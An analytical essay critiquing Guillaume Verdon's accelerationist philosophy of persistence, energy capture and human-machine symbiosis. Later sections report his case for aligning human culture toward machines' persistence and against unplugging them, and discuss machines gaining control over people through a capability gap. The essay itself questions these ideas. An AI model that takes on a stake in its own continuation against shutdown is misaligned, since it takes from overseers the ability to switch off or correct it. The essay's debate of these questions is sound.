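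If happiness is good wherever it occurs, machines might produce more of it than people can, and with fewer resources. A commenter under *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* pointed this out with some amusement. Utilitarians in EA, who want as much well-being in the world as possible, more or less have to accept that "Humanity isn't special", the commenter said, yet they also talk about preserving humanity forever. The commenter had thought that exposing this contradiction was a major point of the original e/acc manifesto.

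This is a fair point against strict utilitarians, but many people in EA are not strict utilitarians, and even those who are can think that keeping humans alive is the best bet for now. The point does very little to defend Verdon, because if both views would accept the loss of humanity in exchange for a large enough gain, both have the same problem.

Growth can increase while everyone involved is miserable. Happiness at least has to be felt by someone, so anyone who tries to increase it has to start with the eight billion people who already have feelings, and would count their suffering as a loss.

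### Cancer also grows

The hosts then spent six minutes on "Cancer Also Grows?", the objection that if growth makes things good, a growing tumour is good. Since it plainly isn't, something other than growth must make things good. A reader of Mowshowitz's notes had made the point more bluntly, writing that the word for the entities most inclined towards growth is "cancer", which tends to kill its host and evolve around attempts to restrain it.

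The comparison is closer than it looks, because cancer is a case of natural selection. *The Price Of Not Being Cancer* explains that a random mutation may let a cell divide faster, ignore signals that trigger cell death, or grow without the usual signals from neighbouring cells. That cell outcompetes the others, and its descendants pick up more such mutations. After 30 doublings, one cell becomes about a billion, weighing roughly a gram, and ten more doublings make a kilogram. If growth is the standard, the tumour does better at every step, including the steps that kill the patient.

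Verdon's most obvious reply is that cancer is bad at growing in the long run. The tumour dies with the patient, who if healthy might have had children and built a company. So anyone who wants as much growth as possible over the centuries should want to cure cancer. This fits what he told Fridman about old things having to die to make room, since cancer cells don't die when they should.

The reply is good as long as the tumour needs the patient. In 1951, doctors took cells from the tumour that was killing Henrietta Lacks. She died that year at 31, but laboratories have been growing the cells ever since and have produced many times her body weight. By the standard of long-run growth, her tumour was one of the most successful human tissues in history. People are glad to have the cells because studying them led to medicines that help other people, not because the cells kept growing.

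AI still depends on human engineers and power stations, as the tumour depended on its host before 1951. Someone who cares only about growth therefore has good reason to keep us well until machines can maintain themselves.

Verdon could also reply that a tumour is the wrong kind of growth, because it replaces well-organized tissue with a lump that does nothing, whereas the Notes praised civilizations that become smarter as well as larger. This reply is better, but it makes intelligence the standard instead of growth, and a similar objection then applies. *superintelligence is cancer* compares superintelligence to a cancer and human civilization as a whole to the body. It argues that, from a cell's point of view, throwing off the body's restrictions is a huge gain in power. Even if a tumour were intelligent, it would be no better for the patient.

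The body's defences against cancer offer some support for Verdon's view that control of AI should be decentralized. Each cell has its own controls on division, and immune cells look for cells whose controls have failed. But these defences work by limiting growth. Healthy cells need signals from outside before they can multiply, and most accelerationists would strongly object to an economy that ran on that principle.

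Cancer also hasn't wiped out any large species that we know of, because other bodies survive when one dies. This agrees with Verdon's case for variety. But humans have only one civilization so far, on one planet, and even if there were others, their survival would be no comfort to the people in one that died.

### People who decline to be augmented

The hosts spent less than three minutes on "Domesticating AI", presumably Verdon's argument that buyers will breed friendly machines as people bred dogs, and less than three minutes on "AI Humans vs. Humans". The second topic raises a problem with merging with AI that Verdon did not address in his talk with Fridman. If some people merge and others refuse, those who refuse are in the same position towards those who merged as all of us are towards the machines.

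Verdon gave an answer of sorts in the Leahy debate, repeating his view that people could either build things or go and live in the woods, and should be free to choose. Leahy compared libertarians to house cats, which rely completely on arrangements they don't understand or value. The viewer considered this an unfair jab. But the comparison is relevant to living in the woods, because anyone who does so depends on nobody else wanting the land.

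Leahy argued that a society has to limit competition, and that these limits ultimately rest on force. He illustrated this with a remark about shooting that even a strong supporter found inappropriate. Verdon later accused him on Twitter of calling for violence. Mowshowitz thought the remark was a mistake but said it was not a call for violence, because Leahy was describing how any state keeps the peace.

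The Amish are a hopeful precedent. About 400,000 live in North America, mostly without cars or mains electricity, among neighbours who are far better equipped. Their numbers double roughly every twenty years, so they have not died out by refusing technology. But they own their farms under laws that other people enforce, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court let them take their children out of school at fourteen. Their neighbours could have outbid or overruled them but chose not to, partly because they saw the Amish as fellow humans with a right to live as they liked.

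People who refused augmentation would need the same forbearance from neighbours who had less in common with them, and from independent machines too if Verdon's forecast of coexistence came true. He could have promised to support laws requiring this forbearance, though such laws would limit the competition he wanted to speed up. In December 2024, Reason spent another five minutes with him on the question "Will AI make humans irrelevant?"

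## Persistence and human change in Verdon's statements of 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 an interviewer asked Verdon what he would say to people who want the human body to continue, however much better its successor might be, a question Leahy had never quite reached. Verdon answered that he understood the wish, that evolution had given it to us, and that people who stay as they are will die out. He suggested several ways humans could change along with the machines, and said he hoped the two would help each other.

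Steve Hsu, a theoretical physicist who has founded several start-ups, conducted the interview and released it on his podcast Manifold on 2 July. They recorded it for a documentary aimed at non-specialists, at a Berkeley conference attended by many of the people Verdon calls doomers. Hsu said the film had become "doomer-ish" under his colleagues' influence, and *Machine God*, a Manifold episode about making the film, has a chapter on gradual disempowerment. Verdon had plenty of time and a host who agreed with him about most things, but he knew that people unfamiliar with e/acc would be watching.

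He had faced a related question that spring, when he debated Vitalik Buterin on 25 March. Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours d/acc, short for defensive or decentralized acceleration, which means speeding up technology while taking care not to lose control of it. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) lists "how humans stay relevant" among the topics, along with the next 10, 100 and 1,000 years. The longest chapter, at more than 18 minutes, covers autonomous agents and artificial life. The firm reposted the debate for a wider audience on 9 April as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The outline lists topics but not the speakers' answers, and staying relevant is different from surviving, which is what Hsu asked about.

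### The man who is wedded to his "ape body"

Hsu described someone who accepts that physics may favour ever greater intelligence but is "wedded to this ape body". This person doesn't care that something much better might come along, and says that if humans go away, "nothing can compensate me for that."

Verdon told Manifold that we have evolved to want to maximize the "mutual information of our selfish bits with the future". Some are genes and others are memes, ideas that spread from person to person. He said he understood this bias, because without it our ancestors would not have had children. But he said "you have to take yourself out of being in the game" and look at the world as a big Petri dish in which every tribe and subculture competes for territory.

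In 2023 Verdon had traced loyalty to "team human" to our genes without saying what we should do about it. Now he wanted people to step outside that loyalty, at least for a moment. He called this a "mean field" view, after a method in which physicists replace the pull of each particle on its neighbours with an average. The method predicts a magnet's behaviour well because it ignores the individual atoms. Someone who looks at humanity this way will probably see the competition more clearly, but will leave out what matters to Hsu's man, who belongs to one of the colonies in the dish and already knew that others might outgrow it.

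Verdon added that "lifelike matter" is extremely rare and precious, and that we need a "substrate-agnostic" morality because people will soon seriously debate whether machines are conscious. He then lost track of the question and asked Hsu what it had been.

### From burning energy to lasting

The Notes of 2022 started from the tendency of matter to capture and dissipate energy. Verdon now starts from persistence, a system's continuation through time. He takes the idea from Karl Friston, a British neuroscientist known for the free energy principle.

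*Self-Evidencing Through Hierarchical Gradient Decomposition* (2025) summarizes that principle as saying that anything that lasts as a distinguishable thing has to keep its "surprise" low. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of what the system senses. If a kind of fish spends 99.9 per cent of its time in water, being wet gives it about 0.001 bits of surprise and lying on a beach gives it about 10. A fish that is often surprised in this sense soon dies. Creatures can't calculate their surprise directly, so in Friston's theory they reduce variational free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than surprise. They do this by perceiving the world more accurately or by acting to make it more predictable.

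Verdon built on this in several places in the interview. Put together, his argument runs:

1. Things that last have to predict their surroundings well enough to avoid whatever would destroy them.
2. As their surroundings become more complex, they have to become smarter.
3. They also need energy to maintain themselves and to grow.
4. Persistence, intelligence and energy capture therefore rise together, and the Kardashev scale measures their progress.

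He concluded that maximizing all of these is good. The new starting point is better than the old one, because something that uses a lot of energy and disappears within weeks no longer looks like a success.

The third step joins two different quantities that are both called free energy. Verdon meant the one used in physics and defined it as "energy minus entropy", which is nearly right, although the entropy must first be multiplied by the temperature. Friston's quantity measures how badly a system predicts. *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) explains that it is "not a thermodynamic potential". A system that minimizes Friston's free energy stays in the states it expects, whereas one that minimizes physical free energy moves towards equilibrium with its surroundings, which for an animal means death. A theory about minimizing Friston's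 free energy therefore does not directly support a programme of capturing as much physical free energy as possible.

Verdon claimed only that persistence is "correlated with" capturing energy, which is true up to a point, because everything alive needs energy. But a giant tortoise burns far less energy per gram than a mouse and outlives it by a century, and bacterial spores can lie dormant for decades using almost none. A civilization that wanted above all to last might choose to stay small. Verdon would answer that a larger one could deflect asteroids and live on several planets. That is a good reason to grow, but only as far as safety requires.

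He also treated a law about what lasts as if it described what everything wants. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for growing AI out of many small units that survive only if they predict well, describes Friston's principle as "not a goal or reward but a physical law". The researcher doesn't tell the units to minimize free energy, but those that happen to do so remain and the others disappear. Verdon spoke instead of "every system trying to maximize its persistence". Things can last without trying to, as hard pebbles do on a beach where the sea has ground the soft ones into sand.

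He said he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab to work on the theory and hoped to explain his thoughts more carefully in peer-reviewed papers. He gave no titles or dates. To formalize the theory, he would have to specify which system's persistence it maximizes and over what period.

### Why persistence instead of happiness

Verdon wants persistence to replace the pleasure and pain that many utilitarians count. Pain, he said, is "just a gradient of your estimator of persistence", a noisy signal that you may be about to die or lose the chance to have children. He would rather measure persistence directly, because he thinks people will otherwise end up maximizing pleasure with drugs, slot machines and virtual reality.

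Verdon's account of where pain comes from is probably right in outline, but it does not follow that pain matters only as a signal. A doctor gives morphine to a dying woman even when nothing can prolong her life, and her pain is no less worth relieving because it is no longer useful as a signal. A reader who commented on Hsu's post of the interview took the opposite view from Verdon's, arguing that moving towards pleasure and away from pain is "the very essence of consciousness" and that the question to ask about machines is whether they can feel either.

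Verdon tried to leave suffering out of his account but still appealed to it. He recalled asking rationalists "What is suffering?" and told Hsu that it isn't even an objective thing in physics. Minutes later he said that since nobody can stop progress, we can at least decide not to "cause unnecessary suffering on the way there". He was also horrified by the idea of adapting humans to Mars by letting most of them die there, and preferred to engineer their genes beforehand. These reactions are decent, and they come from a concern for people that has no basis in his physics.

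### Whose persistence counts

Friston's principle covers anything with a boundary between its inside and the outside. A cell and a person each have one, and arguably so does an ant colony or a company. These things can't all persist together. When a honeybee stings a bear, it dies but the hive survives, and skin cells die every day so that the body can go on.

In one interview, Verdon spoke of the persistence of a person's genes and ideas, of families, companies and clans, of the human genome, of civilization and of machines. He named civilization as his own concern, saying "I'm just trying to maximize the coherence time of civilization" and to "be impartial". He added that people can try to preserve the human genome, but didn't say that he would help them.

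"Coherence time" is a term from quantum computing, Verdon's old field, for how long a quantum state lasts before noise destroys it. Physicists can measure it because they know what state they prepared. Civilization has no prepared state to compare against, and there is no agreed test for whether it is still the same civilization. Modern Egyptians live where the pharaohs did but have a different language and religion, so historians could disagree about whether Egypt has lasted 5,000 years. If machines kept our mathematics, languages and property records in use after the last human died, someone could reasonably say that civilization had never lost coherence.

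### Bits that outlive their owners

Mutual information gives Verdon's idea of persistence an exact meaning, at least for the "selfish bits" he said we want to send into the future. It measures how much one thing tells you about another. If X is a fact about the present and Y a fact about the future, then

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is our uncertainty about X before we look at Y, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, both in bits.

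Take a village that either buries its dead or burns them. If the two are equally likely, learning which it does is worth one bit. The next generation copies the custom but switches to the other one with probability p, and the formula becomes

I = 1 + p log2 p + (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

When p is 0.1, about 0.53 bits of the original one bit survive. When p is 0.5, the result is as random as a coin toss, and nothing survives. Repeated copying increases the loss. If each generation switches with probability 0.1, 0.32 bits are left after two generations, 0.08 after five and less than 0.01 after ten. This is the danger Verdon had in mind when he said that anyone who drifts too quickly loses mutual information with their "original anchor".

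The formula does not specify whether the descendants are human. Suppose the villagers' grandchildren have moved to a city and follow the old custom only seven times in ten, while a machine trained on the parish records reproduces it nine times in ten. The grandchildren carry 0.12 bits and the machine carries 0.53. If the grandchildren die childless, the machine still carries 0.53 bits. Today's language models have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so a civilization of their successors might hold a great deal of information about us even if it included no humans.

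Preserving genetic information isn't enough for human survival either. One copy of the human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes. A child inherits only half of each parent's genes, so a hard drive containing a parent's complete genome shares more genetic information with that parent than the child does. Yet few people would choose the hard drive over the child. Neanderthals are still extinct, even though biologists have read most of their genome from old bones.

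The measure also doesn't depend on whether the future resembles us, so a future that reliably inverted everything we value would count as preserving us perfectly. If the villagers' descendants always did the opposite of their ancestors, p would be 1 and mutual information would again be a full bit, because anyone could work out the old custom by reversing the new one.

Verdon used mutual information to explain an evolved desire and did not propose it as the whole of ethics, but he took comfort from something like it. He told Hsu's co-producers that he didn't need to live forever, because he was leaving behind "bits of information" in culture and technology that would outlast him, and "that brings me peace". He thought he had tweeted enough for someone to distil a model of Beff. Many people take similar comfort when they think about their own deaths, but they usually assume that other people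 will be alive to remember them.

### Four paths, and being at peace with them

Verdon presented the human future as a trade-off between standing still and changing too fast to remain oneself, and he described four outcomes:

- People keep their biological bodies and stay "static". They "progressively become low fitness and die out".
- People remain biological but change very quickly, perhaps with machines guiding their genetics.
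- People merge with machines, by means of anything from wearable devices to "full implants". Phones and smartwatches have already made us hybrids, in his view.
- Machines "completely unanchored from humans" live on their own, perhaps in a halo of computers around the Sun.

Verdon said he was "at peace with all these paths happening" because "anything that can happen will happen."

The first prediction is the harshest thing he said about Hsu's man, and it depends on the assumption that people whose bodies stay the same will keep living the same way. Over the past 12,000 years human bodies have changed only slightly, but the population has grown from a few million to eight billion because people changed their tools and customs. Someone could keep the same "ape body" and go on using new medicine and machines indefinitely. That person might still lose a competition with machines, but fitness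 depends on the environment, which would include any laws and property rights people had established. Giant pandas are poorly suited to a world full of people, but their numbers have risen because people decided to protect them.

Verdon is not at peace with every future. When Hsu asked for a nightmare, he described a world government with a single AI that manipulates everyone, so that democracy becomes an illusion. "I would rather die than let that outcome happen," he said, or else move to Mars. He clearly believes that people can prevent some futures and that this one is worth preventing, even though he should be at peace with it too if whatever can happen will happen. So when he says he is at peace with unchanged humans dying out, he probably means both that it is inevitable and that he minds it less than this nightmare.

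The remark can be read more charitably. Something descended from us survives on the second and third paths, so Verdon may have been picturing many different descendants rather than an empty Earth. He may also have thought that very few people would stay on the first path once the others were open. Hsu saw this possibility and returned to his question. He said doomers might accept all of that, but if "the little ape-like thing" is going to disappear, they want a veto.

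### "Accelerate or die"

Verdon did not say whether he would grant the veto. He said that every bit of information is fighting for its existence, and that "my message has always been to accelerate or die". When Hsu suggested he meant that the slow will lose to the fast, Verdon agreed but used milder words: "You just get faded out." The phrase "accelerate or die" also appears in the title of Lonsdale's undated interview, *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*.

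The slogan works much better as advice to a company than as advice to the person Hsu had described, who loses either way. He dies out if he refuses to accelerate, and if he accelerates, he moves faster towards a world in which, on Verdon's account, bodies like his survive only by becoming something else.

Verdon replied that the body would change anyway, because genes would keep drifting even if we switched off every machine. He asked, "what does it mean to preserve what is currently?" This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to preserve humanity exactly as it is, but Hsu's man needn't want that. A woman can hope for grandchildren without minding what colour their eyes are. A data centre is clearly not her grandchild, even though there is no sharp line between humans and their distant descendants.

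He also said that being an accelerationist gives you "a literal evolutionary advantage". He argued that people who build useful technology gain money and status, so their ideas and genes are more likely to be passed on, whereas a doomer in a bunker is selecting himself out of the gene pool. This may be true of ideas, but the evidence on genes suggests the opposite, since the countries that have taken up new technology fastest tend to have few children. South Korean women were having about 0.75 children each in 2024. At that rate, each generation is a little over a third the size of the one before, and every twenty of today's young adults would have fewer than one great-grandchild between them.

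Hsu offered a compromise on the doomers' behalf, in which they would take as much variety and experiment as they could get, so long as someone kept the chance of a disaster for humans as low as possible. Verdon said "you can't make that trade", because ruling out rare, unpredictable events would also rule out the big innovations. Yet people make that trade in markets all the time. Limited liability lets a founder lose her company but not her house, and it has encouraged far more risk-taking than it has prevented. Preventing the worst outcomes while keeping the best ones is difficult with AI, because the same system might produce either, but that difficulty is a reason to work on it.

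Verdon believes in hyperstition, the idea that expecting a future helps to bring it about, and he told people worried about AI doom that it becomes much less likely if they stop thinking about it. He has a point that attention to a danger can help cause it, since researchers who study dangerous viruses do sometimes let them escape. But in the same interview he imagined a stagnant civilization that persuades itself asteroids are "not a problem" it has to think about, and then one hits. He faults that civilization for ignoring a danger, which conflicts with his advice about AI unless he has a separate reason to believe that AI is not like the asteroid.

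Verdon reassured Hsu, a fellow physicist, that the arrival of human-level AI would feel smooth. He compared it to falling into a black hole, whose edge looks from far away like a place where physics breaks down, though someone crossing it notices nothing special. The comparison is accurate, but it is also alarming, because someone who has crossed the edge can never come back and will reach the real singularity at the centre, which Verdon mentioned and called "a different story". People who fear a gradual loss of control also expect each day to seem no different from the one before.

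### Symbiosis

Verdon hoped for a better relationship between humans and machines than he forecast. He wanted to "engineer a symbiotic outcome" in which neither is a parasite on the other and AI helps people live longer, become more intelligent and solve their health problems.

Some symbiotic partners are even less equal than Hendrycks's corals and algae. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria that another cell took in well over a billion years ago. They have persisted, and a typical human cell contains hundreds of them, but they have lost nearly all their genes (37 remain in humans) and can no longer live outside the cell. If humans had a similar place inside a machine civilization, the arrangement would still count as symbiotic, so most people would want to know more than that before agreeing to it.

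Verdon also hoped that alignment would run both ways. People talk a lot about aligning machines to human will, he said, but he was also interested in how to "align humans and our culture" towards the persistence of machines. He said today's models have "little to no interest" in their own survival. They start up, read their notes like the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, do some work and shut down. But if later machines do want to persist, he argued, a human subculture bent on unplugging them and bombing data centres could start a needless war.

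That is sensible advice about conscious machines, if we ever have them, and a decent person might give it for the machines' sake. But it is hard to reconcile with his theory. He said near the end that every system does things that maximize its persistence, and that "that's just reality". If so, today's models are an exception that needs explaining, and their indifference to being switched off gives no reason to expect the same of their successors. He also wants everyone to own a personal AI that keeps learning, which would need the lasting memory that the man in *Memento* lacks. And the more committed a culture is to keeping machines running, the harder people will find it to switch off one that turns out to be dangerous.

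Verdon's old worry about concentrated power raises a bigger problem for symbiosis. He now described the danger as a "huge gap in capabilities", because whoever had the better AI could model a rival's behaviour and so control it. The argument applies to machines as well as to companies and countries. A machine that understood people much better than they understood it would have the same advantage over all of us, as the doomers have been saying.

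He would presumably answer that people will have machines on their side. He called for "a Second Amendment for AI compute", repeating an idea he had discussed with Reason in December 2024, and for a matching right to "synthetic speech". The personal AI he had called for since 2024 would be "an extension of themselves" for its owners. This would do much to stop some humans from dominating others, but if a person's own AI becomes far more capable than she is, her safety depends on its wanting to remain an extension of her.

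### Brains that run on 20 watts

Towards the end of the conversation about physics, Hsu imagined aliens visiting the solar system and admiring a civilization that captured half the Sun's energy. He said that maximizing energy capture is quite a different goal from "ape happiness", and that the brains it requires might be very different from ours. He asked whether this was a fair account of e/acc's goal. "Yeah, totally," Verdon answered, but added that "it doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind".

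His reason was that the brain is efficient and nobody has tried to improve it. A very clever person thinks on 20 watts, while he guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model needs a cluster that draws around a megawatt. He praised genetic selection companies, one of which Hsu had founded, and told people that "if you believe in the biological substrate, then accelerate it". He meant this as encouragement, and it is the friendliest thing he said about human biology, but it also makes our place depend on how well we perform.

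His own figures show how long that performance might protect us. A megawatt is 50,000 times the power of a brain, but a brain needs a body, and the whole person runs on about 100 watts, so the human advantage is 10,000 to one. Verdon told the film-makers that his most important achievement might be "10,000 times more intelligence per watt", which he hopes to get from Extropic's chips. If he succeeded, and his guess about Mythos is right, machines would match people in intelligence per watt. They may already be closer than the 10,000-to-one figure implies, because a cluster that size probably serves many users at once.

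When the film-makers asked Verdon whether he would upload himself, he said "Oh, yeah, absolutely". He advises a company that scans brain tissue, so far only from flies. He dreams of augmenting himself while he is alive and later running "something like my brain" on a thermodynamic computer of the kind he builds. He isn't counting on it, and he thinks entities much smarter than him will come along anyway.

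In one of his last answers, Verdon said, "We need to maximize the intelligence of the universe," both by using more watts and by getting more intelligence from each watt. He described the product of the two as the intelligence of a civilization, "which to me is the ultimate good".
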